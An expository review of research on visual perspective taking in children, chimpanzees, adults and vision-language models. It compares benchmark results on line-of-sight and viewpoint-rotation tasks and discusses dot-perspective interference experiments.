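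The vision-language models of the time did no better. Linsley and colleagues gave them the same instructions and worked examples as the human participants. GPT-4 and Gemini scored 52%, and Claude 3 scored 50%.

A failed linear probe shows only that the answer couldn't be read from the network in a simple form. Linsley and colleagues therefore also fine-tuned most of the networks, adjusting each whole network on thousands of examples of the task instead of training a small classifier on top. After fine-tuning, four of them reached human accuracy on visibility in scenes that were not used in training.

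Linsley and colleagues then tested whether the networks had learned to judge lines of sight or were getting their answers another way. In a new set of pictures, VPT-Strategy, the viewpoint stays fixed while the green camera and the red ball move step by step across the scene. The ball starts out visible to the camera, disappears behind an object and comes back into view. Anyone who traces the line between camera and ball should notice when the object blocks it. People scored 87% on this test too, while the best of the fine-tuned networks scored 66%.

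Linsley and colleagues mapped the parts of each picture that most affected a network's answer. The maps highlighted the camera and the ball, and did so more precisely for networks that had been more accurate on VPT-basic. The networks were therefore using the right objects but still giving wrong answers. Linsley and colleagues infer that the networks had learned to rely on features such as the objects' sizes and positions in the picture, which often correlate with visibility but don't determine it.

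There is good evidence that the networks had not learned to estimate lines of sight, because a network that had should not lose so much accuracy when the camera and the ball move to new places. It is less clear what the networks did instead, and Linsley and colleagues say they couldn't determine it. The human figure for VPT-Strategy comes from only three people. The best network scored 66% on 100 pictures, which is better than guessing, so it had probably learned something that carried over, although the paper describes the networks as dropping back to chance.

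Labash's agents might well have failed a test of this kind. Four of Linsley's networks matched people on new scenes, a stricter standard than the grid-world agents had to meet, but their method still failed when the positions changed systematically.

### Toy figures and the direction they face

*Beyond Recognition* (Góral, Ziarko and colleagues, 2025), the successor to a set of tests called *Seeing Through Their Eyes* (2024), uses photographs of LEGO figures instead of a green camera. The figures have faces and bodies, which the camera lacks, so a model has to work out from a figure's posture which way it is looking. Each of the 144 photographs shows one figure and one object, such as a cat or a wardrobe. The object is on one of four sides of the figure, the figure faces towards it or away from it, and the photograph is taken either at surface level or from overhead. Góral and colleagues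 built the scenes by hand so that they couldn't already be in the models' training data.

The Level 1 question is whether the figure sees the object, assuming that it can see and its eyes are open. The right answer is yes for half of the photographs. GPT-4o scored 87.5%, followed by Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 at 59.0% and Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 56.2%. GPT-4 Turbo, Llama 3.2 and three small Qwen3 models scored between 48.6% and 54.2%.

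Claude 3 Sonnet scored 38.9%, worse than guessing, because for 39 of the photographs its output was an objection that a toy can't really see anything. On the other 105, it was right about 53% of the time, which is close to chance.

Góral and colleagues also asked the models about the parts of the judgement, and the answers show roughly where it went wrong. The models could generally identify where the object was relative to the figure, with the top of the picture treated as north, and scored from 79.9% to 98.6%. They were much worse at identifying which way the figure was facing, and even GPT-4o scored only 72.9%. GPT-4 Turbo nearly always answered "east". It still gave that answer for most pictures after the researchers printed the compass directions on them, and it did so for all eight photographs of a real person.

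Góral and colleagues tested whether the models failed because they misjudged the figure's heading. They told the models which way the figure was facing before asking whether it could see the object, but performance barely improved. The models now had h, and most could already work out the direction of t − a, but they didn't use the two directions together to check whether they matched.

The format may have contributed to this, because Góral and colleagues limited answers to 128 tokens, or roughly a hundred words, and didn't prompt the models to reason step by step. A model also may not need to work out compass directions to answer well. GPT-4o was more accurate about what the figure saw than about which way it was facing, so it may have recognised directly that a figure was turned towards an object.

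Like Labash's grid, these scenes contain no barriers. A model could answer every question correctly by checking whether the figure faces the object, so even a perfect score would have demonstrated only half of what Level 1 perspective taking requires.

### Visibility judgements by models of 2026

All of these results are now out of date as a measure of what the best models can do. Newer tests use newer models, and some again include a barrier in the scene.

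*VB* (Tripathi, 2026) uses pairs of real photographs. After taking the first, the photographers changed one thing in the scene, for example by moving an obstacle or having someone look elsewhere, and took the second. The change also alters the right answer to the question, which makes it harder to score well by guessing what is usually visible in that kind of scene. When a model judged the first photograph correctly, it also judged the second correctly in 79.3% of cases for GPT-5, 65.9% for Gemini 3.1 Pro and 57.0% for Claude Opus 4.5.

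Most of these questions are about what the camera can see, though, so they mainly test whether a model notices obstruction, distance and poor light. Only 21 are about one person's understanding of what another can see, such as whether Bob knows that Alice can't see a card. GPT-5 got 85.7% of these right and Claude Opus 4.5 got 66.7%. The older GPT-4o got 95.2%, which is one reason to be cautious about the ranking. Another is that, with so few questions, a single answer changes a score by almost five percentage points.

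Two other studies from 2026 come closer to the chimpanzee experiments. Both use computer-drawn tables with coloured blocks, an opaque partition and a human figure on the far side who can't see one of the blocks. The model has to list the blocks the figure can see. Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Task Dissociation in Frontier Vision-Language Model Theory of Mind*, gave this task to nine models, including Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.0 Pro, without letting them write out their reasoning first. On average the models answered 71.3% correctly, but this figure is rough because there were only 12 scenes.

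*Asking What a Director Sees Can Change What Vision-Language Models Choose* (Guo, Ren and colleagues, 2026) reports a much larger version, run in September and October with 160 scenes and five attempts at each. A second program, written separately, redrew every scene from the figure's position to confirm which blocks were visible, and the researchers discarded any scene in which a block was partly hidden. They allowed the models a medium amount of reasoning and counted an answer as correct only if it listed exactly the right blocks.

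| Model | Correct answers out of 800 | Share |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Sol | 775 | 96.9% |
| GPT-5.5 | 771 | 96.4% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 764 | 95.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 754 | 94.3% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 741 | 92.6% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 733 | 91.6% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 706 | 88.3% |
| Muse Glimmer-30B | 518 | 64.8% |

Each scene has three or four blocks, so a model that knew exactly one was hidden would guess the right one between a quarter and a third of the time. Even Muse Glimmer-30B, a fairly small model that anyone can download, does far better. Qwen3.8-27B, also small enough for the researchers to run themselves, nearly matches the best of the GPT models, so accurate answers don't require the largest systems.

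It is hard to say how much of the difference between 71.3% and these scores comes from reasoning, because the two studies share only one model, GPT-5.5, and use different scenes and instructions. Reasoning is a plausible explanation, since a model that can write down the positions of the partition and the figure has a chance to combine them before it answers. The models in the LEGO tests failed at this step.

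The "level 0" label also doesn't fully fit these results. As far as anyone outside the companies can tell, the models hadn't practised on these scenes, and Guo and colleagues gave them no worked examples or feedback. The instructions did help, however, by stating that the figure can see a block only when nothing stands between the block and the figure's eyes, and that the partition is opaque. Hare's chimpanzees had to know both already. No one has yet given the models an equivalent of VPT-Strategy with this table, sliding a block past the partition in small steps to see whether the answer changes at the right moment. A model that counted any block close to the partition as hidden might do quite well without tracing a line to the figure's eyes.

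In 2018, Aru and Vicente expected that scaling up existing methods would not be enough for human-level mindreading. They argued that human infants are born with a bias towards faces, voices and eyes, which leads them to learn about other people, and that artificial agents would probably need something similar. They also pointed out that, on some prominent theories of communication, training on huge collections of text would never produce agents that communicate meaningfully with people. That implication now looks wrong. The broader prediction is harder to assess, since listing the blocks that someone can see is a small part of understanding other minds. An agent that can do this may still be unable to work out how those blocks look to the other person. *Egocentric Bias in Vision-Language Models* (2026) reports that 24 models recognised with 90.4% accuracy that another agent sees things differently,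 but were right only 10.3% of the time about how a thing looked to that agent.

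## Working out how a scene looks from elsewhere

The line-of-sight formula doesn't give which side of an agent an object is on, but a person or a program can find this by changing coordinates in two steps. The first step subtracts the agent's position from the object's, which gives the arrow from the agent to the object. The second rotates that arrow by the agent's heading, so that "ahead" means ahead of the agent instead of north.

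Call the arrow (x, y), where x counts squares eastward and y counts them northward, and let θ be the clockwise angle from north to the agent's heading. The object's position relative to the agent is then

right = x cos θ − y sin θ

ahead = x sin θ + y cos θ

A negative first number puts the object on the agent's left, and a negative second number puts it behind.

Suppose Nora is at (0,0) and faces north. The two steps change nothing for her, so an object at (1,2) is one square to her right and two ahead. Karl is at (0,4) and faces south, towards her. Subtracting his position from the object's gives (1,−2). His heading is 180°, which has a cosine of −1 and a sine of 0, so the second step gives right = −1 and ahead = 2. The object is therefore one square to Karl's left and two ahead.

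Nora could have got the same answer by swapping left and right, but that shortcut can fail when Mia faces another direction. Suppose Mia is at (4,2), facing west, and the object is at (1,3), which is again on Nora's right. Subtracting Mia's position gives (−3,1). West is 270°, with a cosine of 0 and a sine of −1, so right = 1 and ahead = 3. The object is on Mia's right too, but swapping would put it on her left. If the object moves to (1,1), it is still on Nora's right but now on Mia's left, because which side of Mia it is on depends on how far ahead of Nora it is.

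The shortcut of swapping left and right can fail even when two people face exactly opposite directions. If Karl moves to (3,4) and keeps facing south, the object at (1,2) is on his right and on Nora's. The shortcut works reliably only for someone straight across the table, so a test that always puts the other person there can't distinguish the shortcut from the full calculation.

### Mountains, turtles and colour filters

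Piaget and Inhelder's three mountains differed in size, and one had snow on top, one a cross and one a hut. The child looked at the model from all sides and sat down. The experimenter then placed a doll somewhere else and asked the child to pick the doll's view from ten pictures. This takes much more than one left–right judgement, because the child has to work out where each mountain lies from the doll's position and which mountains partly hide others, then remember this while comparing pictures. *Picturing perspectives* recounts that Piaget and Inhelder took young children's errors to mean that they can't coordinate several viewpoints. Hundreds of studies followed, many of them designed to show success at a younger age.

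In 1975, Helen Borke replaced the mountains with a farm scene and had Grover from *Sesame Street* drive round it, and children as young as three did well. The same year, Martin Hughes asked children between three and a half and five to hide a boy doll from two policeman dolls among intersecting walls, and 90% of their answers were right. But hiding the doll only requires judging whether the policemen can see it, which is Level 1 perspective taking, so Hughes's result doesn't show that young children can work out how a scene looks from elsewhere.

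Flavell's turtle task is much simpler than the mountains task, with one picture and two possible answers. The adult sits opposite the child, so a child could pass by reversing her own answer. According to *Visual perspective-taking ability in 7- and 12-month-old infants*, Level 2 perspective taking improves considerably between the ages of six and eight or later. Part of that improvement could come from children replacing a shortcut with a method that works from any seat, but the turtle task can't show this.

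Tasks with colour filters involve almost no geometry. In the more demanding of two filter tasks in *How does it look?*, Moll and Meltzoff put two identical blue pictures in front of each of 24 children aged 36 months. A yellow filter stood behind one picture, so an adult on the far side saw that picture as green. The children chose the filtered picture on 79% of trials when she asked for the green one and on 21% when she asked for the blue one. Nothing looked green from the children's side, so they couldn't find the green picture by matching her word to a colour they saw.

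The children might still have reached for whatever was near the filter when they heard an unexpected colour. Moll and Meltzoff tested this with 12 other children by putting a picture that really was green beside the clear half of the screen. These children chose the green picture on 87% of trials. In another experiment, children had to place a blue picture so that it looked green to the adult, which depends on the picture's side of the filter, not its distance from it. They chose the correct side on 79% of trials. When the adult wanted the picture to look blue, they were right on about 60%, which isn't clearly better than guessing. Moll and Meltzoff suspect that the request to make a blue picture look blue confused the children.

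These experiments show that three-year-olds can use the fact that an adult sees a different colour, but it is less clear that they work out what she sees. Before the first test, each child had sat in the adult's chair and watched a blue picture turn green behind the filter, so they could have succeeded by remembering this. *Perspective-Taking*, a critique of how psychologists use the term, gives an example that raises the same doubt. Readers easily say that a scene looks red to a man with a red filter, but the vast majority can't say what colour it looks through a red and a blue filter together. If they were generating his view, adding a second filter shouldn't make the task so much harder, so they seem to be relying on what they know about filters.

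The result for three-year-olds is also not very stable. Jin, Zhou and Meng (2019), in *Level 2 visual perspective-taking at age 3*, gave a version of the blue-and-green task to 24 children of about that age. Eleven answered both requests correctly, five answered one and eight answered neither, so 56% of answers were correct, compared with 79% in the original. Jin and colleagues conclude that three-year-olds have the potential for Level 2 perspective-taking but find it hard to use spontaneously. A short spell of cooperative play raised the children's success rate, but competitive play did not.

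### Adults take longer as the angle grows

Adults make few mistakes on Level 2 tasks, so researchers measure how quickly they respond instead. Surtees, Apperly and Samson (2013), in *Similarities and differences in visual and spatial perspective-taking processes*, showed students pictures of a man sitting in a room with a number on a block near him. The direction he faced differed from the viewer's by 0, 60, 120 or 180 degrees. One group judged whether he could see the number, and another whether it was in front of him or behind him. A third group judged which number he saw, for example a 6 or a 9, and a fourth whether the number was on his left or right.

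In the first experiment, with 64 students, the angle made no difference to the first two groups. In the other two, response times rose linearly with the angle. In a second experiment, 32 other students each made one easy kind of judgement and one hard kind. The hard judgements again took longer at larger angles. Response times for the easy ones varied a little with the angle but didn't rise steadily, and students did best on them at 60 and 120 degrees.

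The delays are short but consistent. In *Monkey Do, Monkey See?* (2025), participants took 630 milliseconds to respond when they shared an actor's orientation. They took about 100 milliseconds longer when the actor was at a right angle to them, and 283 milliseconds longer when the actor faced them.

Surtees and colleagues infer that people make the easy judgements by tracing a line from the man's eyes, and the hard ones by imagining rotating themselves into his position, which takes longer the further they have to turn. They cite an experiment by Kessler and Thomson in which the orientation of participants' own bodies affected their left–right judgements, which would be surprising if participants were doing abstract geometry.

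The mathematics doesn't require this method. Finding whether an object is to the right takes the same arithmetic as finding whether it is ahead, and neither takes more steps at 180 degrees than at 60. Surtees and colleagues suggest that the difference comes from the human body. A face makes it obvious which side of a person is the front, but the left and right sides look alike, so people may find it easier to imagine being in the other person's place and use their own left and right. They also acknowledge that other transformations could solve many Level 2 problems. The steady rise with angle is therefore evidence about how people do the task, and a machine could do it well without showing it.

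### Chimpanzees and the stick that looks longer

A Level 2 test for chimpanzees needs something that looks different to two animals and a reason for one of them to care about the difference. In *Differing views*, Karg, Schmelz and colleagues (2016) stood a board between a chimpanzee and a competitor and attached two equally long bread sticks to the chimpanzee's side. The competitor could see only the tops of the sticks, so the one that stuck up further above the board looked longer to her. She chose first, in private, and then the chimpanzee chose without knowing which stick was gone. A chimpanzee that understood how the sticks looked from the other side should have avoided the one that looked longer to the competitor.

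Sixteen chimpanzees at Leipzig Zoo chose the higher stick less often when a competitor was present than when they were alone. However, they had preferred that stick when alone, and the competitor's presence only reduced their choice of it to chance level. They may have found it more attractive themselves and assumed that the competitor would too.

To rule this out, Karg and colleagues changed the board so that both sticks were at the same height on the chimpanzee's side, and tested 11 other chimpanzees at a sanctuary in Uganda. These animals had no preference when alone, and they didn't avoid the longer-looking stick when they had a competitor. Karg and colleagues conclude that the Leipzig chimpanzees had attributed their own preference to the competitor, without understanding that she saw the sticks wrongly.

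This explanation fits both experiments, but the negative result is weak evidence about whether chimpanzees are capable of Level 2. In training, one stick was longer and the board was transparent, so both animals could see the difference. By the time the subject chose, the competitor had taken the longer stick. The Ugandan chimpanzees still picked the place where it had been on 45% of trials, which was not clearly better than guessing, and the Leipzig chimpanzees did so on 60%. An animal's failure to avoid a stick that only looks longer isn't informative if it doesn't reliably avoid one that is longer.

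Even the 16 six-year-olds struggled with the task. Eight played against the competitor first and chose the shorter-looking stick on 75% of those trials, compared with 43% when alone. The other eight started without a competitor and chose more or less at random throughout, although six-year-olds normally pass Level 2 tests. Karg and colleagues suggest these eight had lost interest or noticed that they got a reward whatever they chose.

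Success would not have required any rotation either. A subject could have solved the problem by judging how much of each stick showed above the board, which amounts to a Level 1 judgement about parts of an object. So this experiment did not test whether chimpanzees can work out which side of a rival something is on.

### The Rotating Figure Task

Prunty and colleagues turned Surtees's experiment into a test for vision-language models. Each picture in their Rotating Figure Task shows a room from above, with a person standing in the centre and a number or letter on the floor. The person can face in any direction, so the test includes cases like Mia's as well as Karl's. The task has 15,000 pictures and 27,000 questions.

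The models were GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini, from 2024, and o3 and o4-mini, from 2025. The 2025 models do extra reasoning before they answer. All four were already old when the study came out in March 2026.

Two controls tested skills that the task requires. In the first, the models had to name the symbol as it appeared in the picture and say which side of the picture it was on. They got 82% to 91% of the names right and 85% to 100% of the sides. In the second, they had to say which wall the person was facing. The models had struggled with this in early trials, so Prunty and colleagues drew an arrow on the person to show the direction. Even with the arrow, the best model, o3, identified the correct side of the room only 75% of the time, or 84% excluding the ambiguous cases where the person faced a corner.

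The first of the three main tests covered Level 1, with questions about whether the person could see the symbol, or whether it was in front of or behind them. The second covered what the symbol looked like to the person, or whether it was on their left or right. The table gives the percentage of correct answers in the second test by the angle between the person's orientation and the viewer's.

| Model | Question | 0–45° | 45–90° | 90–135° | 135–180° |
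|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | Symbol | 81.9 | 51.1 | 20.9 | 7.4 |
| GPT-4o-mini | Side | 71.5 | 53.2 | 43.0 | 25.0 |
| GPT-4o | Symbol | 31.5 | 28.1 | 34.0 | 53.9 |
| GPT-4o | Side | 77.9 | 59.3 | 44.4 | 19.1 |
| o4-mini | Symbol | 44.8 | 28.1 | 32.3 | 57.2 |
| o4-mini | Side | 86.5 | 66.5 | 62.9 | 79.8 |
| o3 | Symbol | 59.7 | 36.8 | 33.1 | 72.1 |
| o3 | Side | 60.9 | 56.4 | 49.9 | 65.7 |

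GPT-4o-mini's fall from 82% to 7% is the study's clearest example of egocentric error. A model that recognised the symbol but guessed which way up it was would be right about half the time. At 7%, GPT-4o-mini must usually have reported the symbol as it looked in the picture, which is correct only when the person shares the viewer's orientation.

The reasoning models did best at 0 and 180 degrees and worse at the angles in between. Prunty and colleagues attribute this to a mirroring shortcut in which the models swap left and right, or turn a 6 into a 9, which works when the person faces the opposite way but not at a right angle. This is consistent with an earlier study by Leonard's group, which found that prompting GPT-4o to reason step by step helped only at 180 degrees. People, by contrast, are slowest at 180 degrees, where the imagined turn is longest.

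But some of the loss in accuracy at those angles has other causes. On the Level 1 questions, o4-mini fell from about 99% to between 81% and 84% at intermediate angles, even though judging whether something is in front of a person requires no mental rotation. It was probably misreading which way the person faced, as the second control suggests. The models may also be bad at reading tilted symbols. A symbol that is upright for a person at a right angle lies on its side in the picture, and the first control used only upright symbols. But trouble reading tilted symbols can't explain why o4-mini also did worse at saying which side the symbol was on. The shortcut explains part of the pattern well, but these controls can't show how large a part.

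In the third test, two symbols lay on the floor, and the model had to answer questions such as what the person saw on their left. This required finding the correct symbol and then working out how it looked to the person. All four models scored 75% to 80% when the person's orientation was close to the viewer's. When the orientations differed by nearly 180 degrees, the two GPT-4o models fell to 2%, and o3 and o4-mini to about 30%. Only o3's skill at opposite views carried over to the study's other task, in which a speaker on the other side of a set of shelves asked for objects.

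### An upright card seen from behind

*Egocentric Bias in Vision-Language Models* tests far more models, but only with an observer directly opposite the camera. For its test, FlipSet, Maijunxian Wang and colleagues photographed cards with letters or digits on the front, each standing upright on a wooden floor with a toy monkey behind it. The models must choose what the monkey sees on the card. If the card shows 81, the options are 18, which counts as correct; 81, the camera's view; 78, which resembles the correct answer; and 87, which is unrelated. Each of the 28 cards appears with the options in 12 different orders.

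The 103 models averaged 8.96% and the best scored 33.9%, while guessing would give 25%. The models chose the camera's view in 75.88% of all answers, which was about 83% of the wrong ones. All the models were publicly available and had at most 90 billion parameters, and some dated from as early as 2023. The results are therefore weak evidence about how the best models of 2026 would perform.

The scores quoted earlier come from 24 of these models, which scored 90.4% on a control question about whether the monkey's view differed from the camera's and 10.3% on the full question. Wang and colleagues also gave the models a second control, rotating the text without any reference to the monkey. They scored 26.1% on it.

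Wang and colleagues argue that a model able to combine the two skills should score roughly the product of its scores on the controls. Qwen2.5-VL-72B, for example, scored 100% and 50.5% on the controls, so it should have scored about 50.5% on the full question, but it scored 33.9%. Twenty-two of the 24 models fell short of their product. They conclude that the models have both skills but can't combine them.

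However, the scoring is based on the wrong view. The answers counted as correct show the card rotated half a turn in its own plane, which is what someone across the table would see if the card were lying flat. But the card is upright and the monkey is behind it. If the card is opaque, the monkey sees only its back. If the print shows through, the monkey sees a mirror image, in which left and right swap but the top stays at the top.

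| Card | Counted as correct | Mirror image from behind |
|---|---|---|
| 81 | 18 | 18, with the 1 reversed |
| q | b | p |
| nod | pou | bon |

The two transformations give similar results for 81 but different ones for most cards with letters. In one of the paper's examples, the model DeepSeek-VL-7B-Chat wrote that a q on a card would look like a p from the opposite side, and chose p. That is the correct mirror image, but it counted as an error. For the card with "nod" on it, the options were "pou", "uop", "don" and "nod", so a model that worked out the mirror image could not have chosen it.

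The 8.96% and 10.3% therefore don't measure Level 2 perspective taking, because a model that understood the scene perfectly would also have scored badly. The argument about combining skills has the same flaw. The rotation control requires a half turn but the monkey scene doesn't, so a model that can turn text upside down has no good reason to do that in the monkey scene. Its score would then fall below the product even if it could combine the two skills. And since 26.1% is hardly better than guessing, the average model had little rotation skill to combine.

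The 75.88% figure is more informative, because the camera's view is wrong however one imagines the card. But some models may have chosen that view because no option seemed right, or because they took the question to be about what was written on the card. The mistake is clear in one case, where deepseek-vl2's explanation was that the monkey was looking at the back of the card "but the number doesn't change". The Rotating Figure Task provides better evidence of egocentric errors, because the symbol lies on the floor and a half turn is the right transformation for someone opposite. GPT-4o-mini scored 7% on that task.

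### Giving a model the other view

If a model answers from the viewpoint of the picture it is given, one remedy is to give it something closer to the other person's view. *Perspective-Aware Reasoning in Vision-Language Models via Mental Imagery Simulation* (2025) uses separate programs to detect the objects, outline them and estimate which way each one faces. It then builds a simplified version of the scene from their output and converts it to the other viewpoint before the vision-language model answers, so the subtraction and rotation happen outside the model. The method should work from any angle if the programs get the positions and headings right.

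*LeRF* (2026) has the model find the person or object whose viewpoint matters, draw the directions from that viewpoint onto the picture, and look at the marked picture again before answering. This addresses the confusion between the camera's directions and those of the person or object.

A third approach is to have the model generate the missing view as an image. Bigverdi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Imaginative Perception Tokens Enhance Spatial Reasoning in Multimodal Language Models*, trained BAGEL, a model that can produce images as well as interpret them. BAGEL gets a view of a simulated room marked with a red X and a question such as whether a chair will be on your left or right if you move to the X and turn left. It learns to generate the view from the X, then answer using both images. In training, the simulator supplies the true view for comparison. The room contains no other person,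 so the task tests the geometry but not whether a model takes account of somebody else.

Bigverdi and colleagues trained several versions of BAGEL on about 20,000 examples and tested them on new questions, in the same simulator and in a different one called Habitat.

| Training | Same simulator | Habitat |
|---|---|---|
| None for this task | 40.3% | 62.7% |
| Correct answers only | 97.5% | 82.0% |
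| Written description of the view, then answer | 83.1% | 70.3% |
| Generated image of the view, then answer | 96.8% | 87.0% |
| Mixture of images and answers only | 97.8% | 87.7% |

Almost all of the improvement came from training on the correct answers. Learning to generate images added nothing in the original simulator and about five percentage points in Habitat, a difference of 15 answers on only 300 questions. Learning to describe the view in words made the results worse. Bigverdi and colleagues suggest that changes of viewpoint are hard to put into language, and that producing long descriptions competes with learning to answer.

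Further tests show that the model didn't rely on the generated image to answer. In the original simulator, the version trained to generate images scored 96.8% whether or not it produced one, and 96.7% when it was given the true view. It had apparently learned to get the answer directly from the first picture. Training may have taught it to do the transformation internally, or it may have learned cues specific to these rooms. There is reason for some caution, because on a small outside test of 66 perspective-taking questions from another collection, the version trained only on answers scored 59.1% and the mixed version 63.6%.

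Generated views matter more in a harder task from the same study. The model gets a map with a path on it and must identify what someone walking along the path would see to one side at the halfway point. It scored 61.1% when it answered directly, 50.4% when it generated the side view first, and 86.7% when it was given the true side view. The true view helped, but the model's own images were often wrong and led to wrong answers.

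A household robot may also have to find out where the other person is before it can imagine their view. *Contextual Observer Grounding* (2026) tests this by giving models several views of a place, none of them from the observer's position. The model has to work out from context where the observer is and then reconstruct what they would see.

### Level 2 scores of newer models

No one seems to have published comparable Level 2 scores for the GPT-6 models that listed the visible blocks accurately. The closest evidence comes from slightly older systems and is mixed.

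Bigverdi and colleagues also gave their questions about the red X to several commercial models without training them on the task. Each question had two possible answers, so guessing would score about 50%. GPT-5, from August 2025, scored 79.8% in the first simulator and 69.3% in Habitat. Two models from December 2025 did much worse. Gemini 3 Flash scored 55.0% and 51.3%, and GPT-5.2 scored 45.5% and 54.0%. GPT-5.2 is probably not that much weaker than GPT-5. The difference may reflect how much reasoning each model did before answering, so these scores are a poor guide to the models' best performance.

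*SpatialSkill* (September 2026) reports results on City-Cube, a test that requires models to relate different views of city scenes. The models included Qwen3.5-27B and GPT-5.6 Luna. On the perspective-taking questions, people scored 87.4% and the best model 51.9%. On general knowledge questions, the gap was only about five points (78.6% to 73.4%), so the models did not struggle with the city scenes in general. GPT-5.6 Luna had done much better when Guo's team asked it to list the visible blocks. The tests are too different to compare directly, but the results are consistent with Level 2 remaining harder for models than Level 1.

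People don't always do well either. *MaRiO* (November 2026) includes questions with three agents, which require several changes of viewpoint in a row. Human accuracy on the whole test was 73.2%. Of the 23 human errors, 13 were errors of direction, in which people rotated, mirrored or reversed the correct answer. On the same 81 questions, Gemini 2.5 Pro, a model from 2025, got 52 right, or 64%. It missed 19 of the 60 that every human evaluator had answered correctly but got 11 of the 21 that at least one had missed, so it wasn't simply failing on the questions that people find hard.

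## Keeping one's own view apart from another's: evidence from people

People who work out what someone else sees still have their own view in mind. Suppose Nora sees three blocks and knows that Karl sees two. She has to remember both numbers and whose is whose. When asked how many Karl sees, she has to pick his number and suppress her own, and when asked how many she sees, she has to do the reverse. If she confuses whose number is whose, she may say "two" when asked about herself. If she remembers whose is whose but can't suppress the number that comes to mind first, she may say "three" when asked about Karl.

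A person can have trouble setting aside their own view even when they are able to infer someone else's. *Seeing it their way* (Samson, Apperly and colleagues, 2010) mentions a patient who couldn't take another person's perspective when he had a strong view of his own, but could infer what the other person thought when his own view was less prominent. In children, the ability to set aside one's own view on false-belief tests correlates strongly with executive function, the general ability to control one's own thoughts and actions.

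The vision-language models that chose the camera's view in FlipSet were wrong. Healthy adults usually pick the right view in simple tasks, but the other view can still slow them down. A person's own view can slow her judgement of someone else's, which is called egocentric interference. Someone else's view can also slow her judgement of her own, which is called altercentric interference.

### The dot-perspective task

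Samson's team measured both kinds with a task that many researchers have since copied. Students saw a picture of a room with up to three red discs on its walls. A human figure, the avatar, stood in the middle and faced the left or the right wall. On consistent trials, the avatar could see every disc that the student could. On inconsistent trials, at least one disc was behind the avatar's back.

Before each picture, the student saw the word "you", "he" or "she", which indicated whose view to judge, and then a digit. The student pressed a button to say whether the digit matched the number of discs visible from that view. If one disc was in front of a female avatar and one behind her, the student could see two discs and the avatar could see one, so the right answer was yes for "you" and 2 and for "she" and 1.

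The interference score is the mean response time on inconsistent trials minus the mean on consistent trials. In the first experiment, the 16 students judged their own view in a mean of 691 milliseconds on inconsistent trials and 643 on consistent ones, which gives an altercentric score of 48 milliseconds. For the avatar's view, the means were 713 and 605, which gives an egocentric score of 108. Errors also rose, from 1% on consistent trials to 7.3% on inconsistent ones, by about the same amount for both kinds of judgement.

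In that experiment, the students never knew whose view they would judge next, so they had a reason to keep track of both. Samson and colleagues removed that reason in two steps, with new students each time. In the second experiment, students judged only one view, their own or the avatar's, for a whole block of trials. In the third, they judged only their own view, and the researchers told them to ignore whatever was in the middle of the room. On half of these trials, a rectangle of similar size replaced the avatar.

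| Experiment | View judged | Consistent (ms) | Inconsistent (ms) | Reported interference (ms) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1: views mixed | Own | 643 | 691 | 48 |
| 1: views mixed | Avatar's | 605 | 713 | 107 |
| 2: separate blocks | Own | 564 | 601 | 37 |
| 2: separate blocks | Avatar's | 563 | 659 | 97 |
| 3: own view only | Own, with avatar | 572 | 594 | 21 |
| 3: own view only | Own, with rectangle | 573 | 567 | None |

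(Some reported scores differ by a millisecond from the difference between the rounded means.)

The rectangle trials used exactly the same disc layouts, but the delay disappeared. The layouts alone therefore don't explain the delay, even though inconsistent trials often had discs on two walls, which might take longer to count whether or not anyone else is in the room.

Samson and colleagues conclude that adults quickly work out what another person can see, even when they don't need the information. The researchers suspect that this process is limited: it may handle only small numbers of objects, and only whether someone sees a thing, not how it looks to them. That would help explain how infants and chimpanzees pass Level 1 tests despite having much less self-control than adults.

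### Arrows, barriers and goggles

Unlike the rectangle, an avatar has a face that points at one wall, and people tend to look where faces point. Santiesteban, Catmur and colleagues (2014) explain in *Avatars and Arrows* how this could produce the delay without any thought about what the avatar sees. If the avatar faces left, its forehead, eyes and nose draw the student's attention that way, so she takes in the number of discs there. She also counts all the discs, as instructed. When the two numbers differ, she has to resolve the conflict before she can answer, and that takes time.

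If this is right, anything that points should produce the same interference. Santiesteban's team gave 28 adults the task with avatars in some blocks and arrows of the same height, area and colours in others. In the half of the experiment that each person did first, altercentric interference was 77 milliseconds with avatars and 79 with arrows.

The 79-millisecond arrow effect comes from people who hadn't yet seen an avatar, so it can't be explained by their having seen avatars first and then treated the arrows as if they could see. In an analysis that included more of the trials, the arrow effect was smaller for people who had already done the avatar blocks (13 milliseconds, compared with 55 for those who started with arrows). The avatar effect fell much less when the avatar blocks came second, from 47 to 35 milliseconds. This is a small hint that avatars and arrows are not fully equivalent,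 though the main comparison found no difference between them.

Heyes (2014), who also worked on the arrow experiments, uses "submentalizing" for general processes, such as distraction and shifts of attention, that produce behaviour that looks like mindreading. She argues that these processes may serve people well in everyday life as a fast alternative to thinking about mental states.

Samson and colleagues anticipated part of this objection. They accept that the avatar's gaze probably draws attention, but point out that in the first experiment students judged the avatar's view faster than their own on consistent trials (605 milliseconds against 643). They argue that judging the avatar's view shouldn't be so easy if the avatar only made some discs more noticeable. This isn't very convincing, because the avatar sees every disc on the side it faces. A student whose attention has gone to that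 side already has the number she needs, without considering what the avatar sees.

A better test keeps the avatar's direction the same and changes what it can see. Samson and colleagues speculated that the interference might disappear if people thought the avatar couldn't see. Researchers have tested this with barriers that block the avatar's view of the discs, and people were still slower on the "inconsistent" trials. Experiments with goggles have given conflicting results. In 2016 Furlanetto and colleagues reported altercentric interference when people knew the avatar's goggles were transparent but not when they knew the goggles were opaque, as one would expect if people were working out what the avatar saw. Two later experiments with opaque and transparent goggles found no sign that people were doing this.

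In *Beyond avatars and arrows*, Westra and colleagues (2021) made the fair objection that arrows have associations with minds, because people make them to show others where to look. They instead used an unfamiliar shape, which they described to some participants as an alien and to others as a mineral formation. Interference appeared in this version of the task too, but participants' beliefs about whether the shape was alive did not affect it.

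Attention may not explain all of the interference either. Some of it seems to come from keeping two tasks ready at once. When researchers weakened the task's pull on attention, the delays shrank for both avatars and arrows, but people still made more errors on inconsistent trials, as long as they sometimes had to judge the avatar's view as well as their own. Samson's results fit this explanation. Altercentric interference was less than half as large in the third experiment as in the first, and students who only judged their own view made no more errors on inconsistent trials than on consistent ones.

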